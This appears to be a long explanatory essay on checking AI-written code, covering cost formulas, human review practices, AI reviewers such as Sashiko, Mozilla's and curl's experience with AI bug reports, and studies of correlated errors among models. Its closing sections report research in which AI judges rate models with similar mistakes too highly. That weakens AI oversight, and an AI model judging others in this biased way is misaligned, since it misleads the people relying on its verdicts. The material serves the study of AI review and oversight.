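| C | Time a person takes to check one response | 5 | 30 |
| E | Price of one response, converted into working time | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| P | Probability that a response is good enough to finish the task | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | Time a person would take without AI | 45 | 45 |
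| FF | Time with AI divided by time without it | 0.49 | 1.60 |

The top of the fraction is the time one attempt takes. The formula divides by P because a model that succeeds on half its attempts needs two on average. A result below 1 means that AI saves time. In the first case, AI halves the time the task takes, and using it would still break even if only about a quarter of the responses were good enough. In the second case, the task takes 60% longer with AI, and about 80% of the responses would have to be good enough to break even.

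Half an hour of checking is realistic for some changes. A practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said reviewing AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it, so checking ten minutes of an agent's work would take 30 to 40 minutes. Glyph also expects people to underestimate C, because they remember the prompt that saved four hours and forget the many ten-minute failures. When a junior developer believes a wrong answer, a senior colleague may have to help fix the result, and both people's time counts towards C.

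Some of Glyph's assumptions have become less accurate since August 2025. The formula counts I as lost time because it assumes the person waits for the model, but many developers now run several agents at once. Agents also test and retry their own work, so a person may see only the last attempt. They take on longer tasks too. If 30 minutes of checking replaced an eight-hour day of work, the result in the second case would drop from 1.60 to 0.15.

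The formula also leaves out the harm done by faults that the checker misses. Setting C to zero in either column of the table gives 0.27, which is better than both of the table's results, even if customers then find the faults. Glyph recognises this and warns that a company whose employees don't check is heading for a catastrophe that no such calculation can capture. Monperrus would replace most of C with more AI, which adds a little to E. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many faults the AI reviewers miss.

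### Three versions of human verification

The strictest version of this view is that people should read every line. Willison tells programmers not to send colleagues a pull request containing code they haven't reviewed themselves. The volume of code makes this difficult. Osmani recounts that the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated change of 13,000 lines partly because nobody had time to review it. Reviewing it would have taken 33 sittings at Glyph's limit of 400 lines each. Even careful reading may not produce understanding. One of Newport's readers spent several days reviewing an AI-written bug fix, which then passed a strict team review. A week later, the reader could barely explain to a manager how it worked.

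A second version is that people should read what is risky. Osmani takes this position in *Agentic Code Review*, where he writes that the idea of a person reading every line "is over". He has Claude Code or Codex sort incoming pull requests into three groups: those that look safe, need work or are high-risk. He spends a few minutes confirming the first group and reads the high-risk changes carefully, but no change merges without his decision. How closely to look depends on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A settings change might get an automatic check and a glance. A change to payments would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by the person who owns that system.

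Osmani would leave people the jobs he thinks models can't take over: taking responsibility for the result, noticing behaviour that nobody specified, and deciding whether a change is worth making. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the engineer David Poll, who similarly argues that code review is for answering the question "Should this be part of my product?" A reviewer may therefore be right to reject a change that has no bugs.

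The weakness of Osmani's approach is that someone has to recognise the risk first. The shop's delivery change is one line long and looks harmless. If an agent puts it in the safe group, a reader will spend only a few minutes on it and may not think to ask about an order of exactly €50.

The third version is that people should check what the program does instead of reviewing its code. Conffab's *Code Review Is Not About Catching Bugs* (2026) reports an argument by Charity Majors, chief technology officer of Honeycomb, that nobody knows whether code works until it is running with enough monitoring to show what it is doing. Honeycomb sells monitoring tools, but the argument doesn't depend on that. This version is close to StrongDM's practice, except that a person, rather than a model, judges the behaviour. This kind of checking would find the €50 fault if somebody placed a €50 order.

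It would not find problems that don't yet affect the program's behaviour. Half of the people Tufano and colleagues interviewed mentioned duplicated code as a persistent problem with AI. If the shop calculates delivery charges in two places, both calculations can be right today, but a fault can appear months later when an agent updates only one.

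## How well AI finds faults in code

Monperrus and the engineer at Trail of Bits disagree about who should verify finished software, but both would have a model look for bugs in it. Many projects already do this. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 39,122 review comments on agent-written changes in popular GitHub projects, and agents wrote 71.6% of them. Their usefulness depends on how many real faults they catch and how much time people lose on false alarms.

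### Faults that human reviewers missed

An unusually large test of recall comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Kernel developers send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, March 2026) announced Sashiko, an AI reviewer that reads every patch sent to the main list and several others. Sashiko uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google, where Gushchin works, pays for the computing.

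The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* describes a review in eleven stages. In the first seven, the model reads the patch with a different concern each time, such as whether the code does what its author says, whether it releases memory correctly, or whether two processes could interfere with each other. The next three stages merge duplicates, drop concerns that the code disproves, and check what remains for false alarms. The last stage writes an email to the patch's author.

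To measure recall, Gushchin used 1,000 recent bug fixes. A kernel developer who fixes a bug normally adds a "Fixes:" line naming the earlier patch that caused it, so Gushchin could check whether Sashiko found the bug in that patch. Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. Gushchin credits the rise to better models and better instructions. The sample includes hard cases, such as build failures and performance problems that are almost impossible to spot by reading, so even a perfect reader would score below 100%.

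Gushchin's test doesn't show whether Sashiko finds more faults than human reviewers do, because it includes only faults that the reviewers missed. They would score zero on it however good they were. The Linux Foundation nonetheless cites those misses as the reason Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level. Suppose 1,000 faults reach the mailing lists and people catch 800 of them. The other 200 get into the kernel, where somebody later finds and fixes them. A test like Gushchin's would use only those 200, and Sashiko would find about 107. Nobody knows how many of the other 800 it would find. If it found 790, its total would be 897, more than the reviewers' 800, but if it found 300, its total would be only 407.

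The test shows that Sashiko is worth adding to human review, since it finds about half of the known faults that people missed. Monperrus's argument depends instead on how many faults people find after the agents have finished.

Sashiko's precision is less certain. Based on limited manual checks, the Linux Foundation puts its rate of false alarms "well within 20% range" and says most of these false alarms are debatable. Gushchin says the tool is rarely completely wrong but sometimes raises too many trivial points, and he asks for better benchmarks.

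*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a disagreement between kernel developers about Sashiko's accuracy. Andrew Morton wants to make Sashiko a compulsory part of reviewing memory-management code, and cites a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes objects that this is the share of reviews that contain a real bug, so the share of individual comments that are right must be lower. The 204 reviews analysed in the post contained 466 findings, or about 2.3 each, so if 60% of the reviews contained exactly one real bug, only about 26% of the findings would be real bugs. The other findings could still be correct remarks about minor issues, which would reconcile Morton's figure with the Linux Foundation's, but the patch's author has to read them all.

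The post, by someone who works on Linux at Microsoft, also reports that about 9% of findings concerned bugs that predated the patch. These findings were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average. Reporting these bugs helps the kernel but makes extra work for the patch's author, who may have touched only a neighbouring line.

Developers seem willing to tolerate some false alarms. In *Everyone insane or what?*, part of a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, pbonzini (2026) wrote that most of the developers they had talked to found the rate of false alarms acceptable. pbonzini added that human maintainers also raise false alarms, but "we just call them questions". Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of pbonzini's patch sets.

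### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to avoid false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a version of Codex that the company trained to review code. They argue that developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, however many bugs it finds. A comment should therefore be worth more than it costs on average:

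Value = P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the probabilities that the comment is right or wrong. C(saved) is the cost that catching the fault would avoid, C(verification) is the cost of having a person check the comment, and C(false alarm) is the further damage if the comment is wrong, including lost trust.

OpenAI gives no values, so this example uses invented ones for the online shop. The reviewer finds a possible crash on gift cards. Catching the crash now would save two hours of work, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to another 20 minutes of lost work. If half of such suspicions are correct, the comment is worth 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes, and the reviewer should post it. If only a tenth are correct, the value is 12 − 10 − 18 = −16 minutes. The break-even point is about 21%. A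 spelling mistake that would cause two minutes of work later isn't worth mentioning even if it is certain, because checking the comment takes longer. But if the suspected fault could leak customer data and cause 100 hours of work, a 1% chance that it is real would be enough to justify a comment.

A reviewer built this way will not report some faults that it detects with low confidence. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the checkers it uses in training models to write code, where it accepts more false alarms.

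An AI reviewer's precision and recall can improve together. When GPT-5 was given only the diff, it made many important comments but raised many false alarms. When OpenAI let it open the rest of the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

OpenAI's automated reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors edit the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. In a separate test on faults that people had confirmed in OpenAI's own code, the reviewer found a smaller share of those in Codex-written code than of those in human-written code. Its recall on Codex's code also fell faster as its computing power was reduced.

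This matters for AI checking AI because the same underlying model wrote and reviewed that code. When reviewing, it may tend to miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes when writing. Or Codex may have already tested its work and fixed the easy faults, leaving harder ones for the reviewer. OpenAI's figures can't separate these explanations. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on code from either source, which seems a little generous given the lower recall.

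Anthropic's product costs more per change. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes a team of agents that search for bugs in parallel. Agents then try to verify each suspected bug, discard those that fail the check, and rank the rest by severity. The developer receives one summary and comments on particular lines. Large or complicated changes get more agents. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25, so a team merging 900 changes a month, about as many as the hiring marketplace Twill, would pay between $13,500 and $22,500. The system can't approve a change, because Anthropic leaves that decision to a person.

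After Anthropic adopted the system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Among changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% got at least one finding, with an average of 7.5. In one case the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped people logging in to a live service. The engineer who wrote the change said they wouldn't have caught the problem.

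Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. I wouldn't read this as 99% precision, because bad comments that engineers ignore without marking aren't counted as incorrect. The rise from 16% to 54% shows that more changes get comments, but it doesn't measure how many faults the agents miss. Both companies also sell the products they are reporting on. OpenAI uses a stricter measure, whether the author edited the code, but an edit doesn't prove that there was a fault. An author may make a harmless edit because that is quicker than arguing.

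### What outside researchers found

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers. The researchers collected 447 human comments that recommended an improvement to a Java or Python project, then had ChatGPT review the files those comments were about. ChatGPT made the same recommendation in only 45 cases, or 10%. The figure rises to 23% if vaguer matches are included, such as when ChatGPT noticed the same problem but proposed a different solution.

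This sample has the reverse of Sashiko's bias. It contains only what people noticed, so people automatically score 100% on it. ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing a person had written. The researchers inspected 292 of these and judged 115, about 40%, to be meaningful. In one, ChatGPT pointed out that code meant to shorten two lists of web domains overwrote the first list with the second, a real bug that the human reviewer had missed. Of the other 177 comments, 68 were not meaningful and most of the rest were generic, such as questions about whether the author was sure about the change.

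The results suggest that people and models notice different things, which would weaken Monperrus's case for dropping human review more than any other possibility. But most of the human comments proposed reorganising code that already worked, so the 10% is weak evidence about faults. ChatGPT did miss every wrong "if" condition that people spotted, and the shop's "greater than 50" is a fault of that kind.

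Crupi and colleagues also used an old model, ChatGPT-4 Turbo, which couldn't explore the repository or run anything. In the later test by Yang and colleagues, the best reviewer caught most of the known bugs in open-source projects, so the overlap is probably much larger now. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a current agent.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. When suggestions included replacement code, developers adopted 56.5% of those from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. For suggestions about defects, the figures were 53.7% and 16.7%.

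Developers adopted a smaller share of defect suggestions from AI agents than from people, but more of them in total. AI agents made 33,019 suggestions about defects, and people made 616. At those adoption rates, developers took up about 5,500 defect fixes from AI and 330 from people. The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers, who more often describe a problem in words and leave the author to write the fix. Still, AI agents can supply many useful corrections despite a low adoption rate, provided that developers can quickly dismiss the five in six suggestions they don't use.

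The adoption rate may also understate how often the AI was right. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the final code was closer to the suggested text than to the original, so they missed cases where the developer fixed the fault in another way. Developers may also have ignored some correct suggestions, because a bot is easier to ignore than a colleague. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI agent started ended with its first comment.

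*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers, but for an easier measure, which is whether somebody had marked the discussion of an AI comment as resolved. Across 54,713 AI comments on Python projects, the rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. Anyone working on the project can mark a discussion as resolved without changing the code, perhaps to clear it from the page, so these are not rates of confirmed faults.

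The ranking doesn't show which product finds faults best either. About 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot's more often suggested a different approach or better documentation, and a developer can accept a documentation suggestion without much thought.

The unresolved comments are more informative because some developers explained themselves. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which a developer had replied to an unresolved comment. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. In 67, the AI was wrong, and in 11, the developer dismissed the comment as poor or irrelevant. In another 112, the code was intentional. Sometimes the AI had correctly described what the program did but couldn't know that the program's owners wanted it that way. Zietsman found the same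 problem when he gave models code without the rule behind it.

### Security bugs in Firefox

Reports of security bugs are better evidence than review comments, because a program's maintainers usually investigate each report and publish a verdict. These reports also show what a model can find in old code that many people have already examined.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's red team* (2026), each report came with a minimal test case, a short piece of input that triggers the bug, which Mozilla's security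 team could run to confirm the bug themselves. Engineers began to release fixes within hours.

Mozilla then built its own system. Its May paper, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, says that earlier experiments had produced too many false alarms to be practical, using models such as GPT-4 that only read the code. In the new system, an agent looks for a bug in a particular file, writes a test case and runs it. If the test doesn't trigger the bug, the system can discard the suspected bug before a person sees it.

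This system used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations, to find 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. One had gone undetected for 15 years because triggering it took a precise combination of events in distant parts of the browser. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

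Mozilla gives a high rating to bugs with certain symptoms, such as a program using memory that it has already released, without checking whether an attacker could use them to take over the browser. Most attacks would need to combine several such bugs. But the bugs are real, because a crash under test is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. People still had a lot of work to do. More than 100 contributed code, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the release.

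### What curl's maintainers confirmed

The maintainers of curl, the file-transfer tool, have received both useless and valuable bug reports produced with AI. From 2019 they paid outsiders for reports of real vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. He blamed the many plausible but baseless reports generated by language models, along with worse reports from people, and curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

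By spring, the confirmed share was back to about 15–16%, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*, even though nearly every report now showed signs of AI. At that rate, the team investigates six or seven reports to find one vulnerability, compared with 20 at 5%. Ending the payments probably discouraged careless reporters at about the same time as the models improved, so the recovery isn't all due to better AI.

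When Mythos scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code, the model's confidence was a poor guide to which findings were real vulnerabilities. The report, which curl received in May, listed five as "confirmed". The security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg found no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools, which had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in less than a year. But he also wrote that AI tools in general are far better at finding security flaws than traditional analysers, and that curl's merged code would be worse without the AI reviewers that now comment on pull requests alongside human reviewers.

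The latest large batch, of 45 claimed vulnerabilities, arrived on 5 November from OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, curl's maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as "just bugs". Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, since it recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

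The scanner's precision was therefore 11% if a fault means a vulnerability, and 91% if any bug counts. Most of the model's reports identified real bugs but misjudged their severity. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Many of the bugs also required combinations of options that real users are unlikely to try. A test can prove that such a combination misbehaves, but someone who knows how people use curl has to judge whether that is a security problem.

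The same service has found at least one serious flaw. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to report a bug that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg calls the bug one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The report included everything needed to reproduce the attack. The security team confirmed the bug within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

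By November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In late May it expected to publish its thirtieth of the year, so about 50 were found after the Mythos scan, which found one. Some of these may be in code written after the scan, but the scan probably missed many more vulnerabilities than it found. A short list of findings from a capable model is weak evidence that few vulnerabilities remain, even in a program as heavily tested as curl.

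People at curl still decide whether each report is real and how serious it is, and they often have to write the fix. In October, Stenberg described the main maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities publicly, partly to get more help assessing and fixing them. When Stenberg wrote about the 45 OSS Scanner reports, the team had reached a first verdict on all of them, but eleven bugs were still unfixed.

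## Whether AI review makes the finished program more correct

An AI reviewer can find real faults and still leave a program worse off, because someone has to act on its reports and a repair can break working code, as Claude's rewrite of Vendetect did. Recall and precision measure only how well a reviewer finds faults. To learn whether review makes software more reliable, researchers have to compare how many programs are correct with and without it.

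In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (run through Codex) write programs and review both their own and each other's.

### Two models in both roles

The experiment used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that collects recent problems from programming contests. Each problem has a precise statement and a hidden set of tests. The problems all came out after the models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised the solutions. A writer model produced a complete Python program. A reviewer model then read the problem and the program, looked for faults, and returned either the original program or a corrected one. The reviewer couldn't run any code. The researchers ran the hidden tests on the program it returned.

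| Writer | Reviewer | Correct programs | Pass rate | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 83 | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| Codex | Codex | 98 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Codex | Claude | 104 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
| Claude | None | 106 | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | Codex | 96 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |

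Review by either model improved Codex's programs a lot, but not Claude's. When Claude reviewed its own programs, it broke as many as it fixed, and when Codex reviewed them, the pass rate fell by almost nine percentage points. That fall is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons).

No pairing beat Claude working alone, which also cost about half as much as Codex with Claude as its reviewer. A team that could choose either model would have done best here by having Claude write the program and skipping the review.

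Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases by hand. In one, Claude had solved a problem about medians correctly, and Codex replaced the solution with a different design that failed. In another, Codex reviewed its own program and deleted a check that protected an edge case. The successful reviews they describe mostly kept the writer's design and repaired one detail, but the researchers didn't count how often each kind of edit happened. In at least one of Claude's 26 fixes, the program was already sound, and Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading it.

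### When a review pass does more good than harm

Let p be the share of drafts that are already correct, f the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer fixes, and r the share of correct drafts that the reviewer breaks. The review then changes the pass rate by:

Gain = (1 − p) × f − p × r

Codex wrote 33 wrong programs and 83 correct ones. Claude fixed 26 of the wrong programs (f = 79%) and broke 5 of the correct ones (r = 6%). The share of correct programs therefore rose by 0.284 × 0.788 − 0.716 × 0.060, or about 18 percentage points.

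Claude wrote 10 wrong programs and 106 correct ones. Codex fixed 3 of the 10 (30%) and broke 13 of the 106 (12%), so the share of correct programs fell by about 9 percentage points (0.086 × 0.30 − 0.914 × 0.123). Codex broke correct programs at twice the rate Claude did, and it also had more correct programs to break and fewer wrong ones to fix than Claude did.

A review pass helps only if r/f is smaller than (1 − p)/p. The table shows the highest damage rate a reviewer can have before it does more harm than good.

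| Drafts already correct | Limit on r if the reviewer fixes every wrong draft | Limit on r if the reviewer fixes 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 30% |
| 71.6% (Codex) | 40% | 12% |
| 91.4% (Claude) | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

A more accurate writer therefore needs a reviewer that breaks fewer correct programs. When 99% of the writer's programs are correct, even a reviewer that fixes every wrong one does net harm if it breaks more than about 1% of the correct ones. Claude's review of its own work made no net difference, because it fixed 30% of the wrong drafts but broke 2.8% of the correct ones, which came to the same number of programs.

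The fix rate may also fall as the models writing the code improve, because the faults that remain are harder to fix. Claude fixed 79% of Codex's wrong programs but only 30% of its own. The 30% comes from just ten programs, though, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Most commercial reviewers are less exposed to this problem than the experiment suggests. Xiang and colleagues required the reviewer to return a whole program, with no separate step for deciding whether to change anything. They suspect that this encouraged Codex to rewrite programs it should have left alone. A reviewer that only comments can break code only if a person or an agent acts on a wrong comment, so OpenAI's practice of withholding low-confidence comments should reduce r, but also f.

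### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment used contest problems, which fit in one file and come with a complete specification. It doesn't cover changes that break another part of a large program or requests that leave something out, where reviewers most need to know the project. It also tested only one pair of models, one review pass and one set of prompts. Newer versions of the models may behave differently, and a reviewer that could run tests would probably have done better.

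Some of Codex's gain may have come from extra computing rather than from review itself. Codex took 38 seconds to write a program and Claude took 86, which suggests that Claude had already done much of its checking before it answered. With self-review, Codex took 68 seconds and came closer to Claude's result. The researchers didn't test whether Codex would have gained as much from thinking longer before its first answer, although OpenAI offered a higher effort setting.

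In the experiment, the reviewer's skill mattered more than its independence from the writer. Claude reviewed both models' drafts better than Codex did. The difference was significant on Claude's own drafts, where Codex was the independent reviewer, but on Codex's drafts it was only six programs, which could be chance. These results weaken the case for independent review made by companies that sell stand-alone reviewers. CodeRabbit's *code review needs independence* warns that a single family of models carries the same assumptions into writing and reviewing. Friedman (2026), whose company also sells AI review, raises the same concern in *AI monocultures*.

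The experiment also doesn't show whether Codex or Claude should write the code when the other reviews it. Codex passed 104 problems with Claude reviewing, and Claude passed 96 with Codex reviewing, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

### Models that correct themselves

The idea that a model can't usefully check its own work comes mostly from older research. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that models became less accurate when they reconsidered their answers in the same conversation without outside feedback. A model can change a right answer to a wrong one when it reconsiders, which is the kind of error the damage rate r measures.

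Results for code were a little better. According to Xiang and colleagues' summary, Olausson and colleagues had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repair programs that had failed tests. Models that repaired their own programs improved only modestly, because they were poor at explaining what was wrong. The largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's work. Human debugging also worked much better than the models' feedback on their own code.

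The broad claim is now out of date for code. Codex reviewed its own programs without feedback, fixed 21, broke 6, and gained 13 points. The most likely reason is that models have improved. The prompt may also have helped, because it presented the draft as a submitted solution and didn't ask the model to reconsider its own answer. Olausson's finding that a reviewer helps most when it is stronger than the writer still holds.

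Song tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a new conversation. He had Claude Opus 4.6 plant 150 errors in 30 pieces of work: ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then looked for the errors, either in the conversation where it had produced the work or in a new one. On a score that combines precision and recall, it got 27.1% in the old conversation and 28.6% in the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Song asked for a second review in the old conversation, the score was 21.7%, significantly lower than in the new one.

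Song's results warrant caution because he is the only author, he used an automatic matcher to identify which errors each review had found, and he could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output. He excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

### What a second reviewer adds

The benefit of Monperrus's plan to merge only what several agents approve depends on whether the reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share q of all faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a share q². If their misses have a correlation c, which is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for reviewers that always miss the same faults, the share that escapes both is:

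Missed by both = q² + c × q × (1 − q)

The extra term is the covariance of the two reviewers' misses. Score each fault 1 if a reviewer misses it and 0 otherwise. The variance of that score is q(1 − q), and multiplying it by c gives the covariance. Here is the result for 100 faults and two reviewers that each miss half of them:

| Correlation c | Faults missed by both | Extra faults the second reviewer catches |
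|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |

The formula also implies that the second reviewer catches a share (1 − q)(1 − c) of the faults that the first misses. Correlation therefore reduces the second reviewer's catch rate by a fraction c. At c = 0.4, a reviewer that would catch half the faults in unreviewed code catches only 30% of those the first reviewer missed.

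Correlation matters even more when each check is very good. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one input in a million. A correlation of 0.1 between their failures raises that to about one in 10,000. With excellent checkers, nearly all the faults that escape do so because of weaknesses the checkers share.

More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of two reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of good changes, requiring both to approve could block up to 19% of them. Agents would then edit working code to satisfy the objections.

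### People and agents share their mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The method protects against a fault only if most versions don't have it.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about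 ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

About half the faults appeared in more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer, which stores numbers with limited precision. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. The programmers hadn't copied from one another, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame.

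Supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the pair defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded only that the method may be less reliable than calculations that assume versions fail independently suggest, not that it fails. Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify this assumption at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

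Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) have since repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents, which used a total of 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. The other 21 tended to fail together, with 429 joint failures when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

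Using different agents didn't reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. In 158 pairs, the two programs came from different agents and each had at least one failure. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence for the method, but a single program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times, much closer to the 131 for groups of three. Voting is very good at overruling one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

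*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a broader set of tasks. Twelve models, mostly small or older ones, wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share that were fully correct from 88% to 91%. That is 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%.

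The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest and smallest values a problem permits. The shop's order of exactly €50 is an edge case, so several models could easily get it wrong together. Changing the instructions made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Monperrus's proposal relies on varied instructions as well as varied models, and this result weakens the case for varying the instructions. But Nogueira and colleagues only varied how they asked for a program. Telling reviewers to look for different things, as the Linux reviewer Sashiko does, might do more to reduce the overlap in their mistakes.

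### How strongly models' errors are correlated

Programs that fail on the same inputs show that their writers share mistakes, but reviewers might share fewer or more. Few studies measure this directly in code review, so most estimates of c come from tests in which models answer questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 current models and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.46 on a mixture of easier questions and 0.38 on harder ones. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. On the easier questions, the correlation was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families. On the harder ones, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

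*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges that labelled pieces of text. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × c), converts n judges with average correlation c into an equivalent number of independent votes, which here is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/c, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the roughly 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if they were independent.

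Chen also shows that correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to predict how often a whole group fails together. In a larger pool of 67 models, all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the pairs. All the models failed on 7.9% of a set of coding tasks, so no system that votes or chooses among their answers could have scored above 92.1%. A reviewer that repairs programs could score higher, because it can write a solution that none of the models produced at first.

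Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Unlike c, this measure counts only questions that both models got wrong. A reviewer that solves the problem itself and compares answers will approve a mistake that it also made. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

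Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

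Both of these studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continued, AI reviewers would become less useful as checks on one another just as people came to rely on them more. But in code, Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones. Nobody knows yet which pattern holds for today's best models when they review code.

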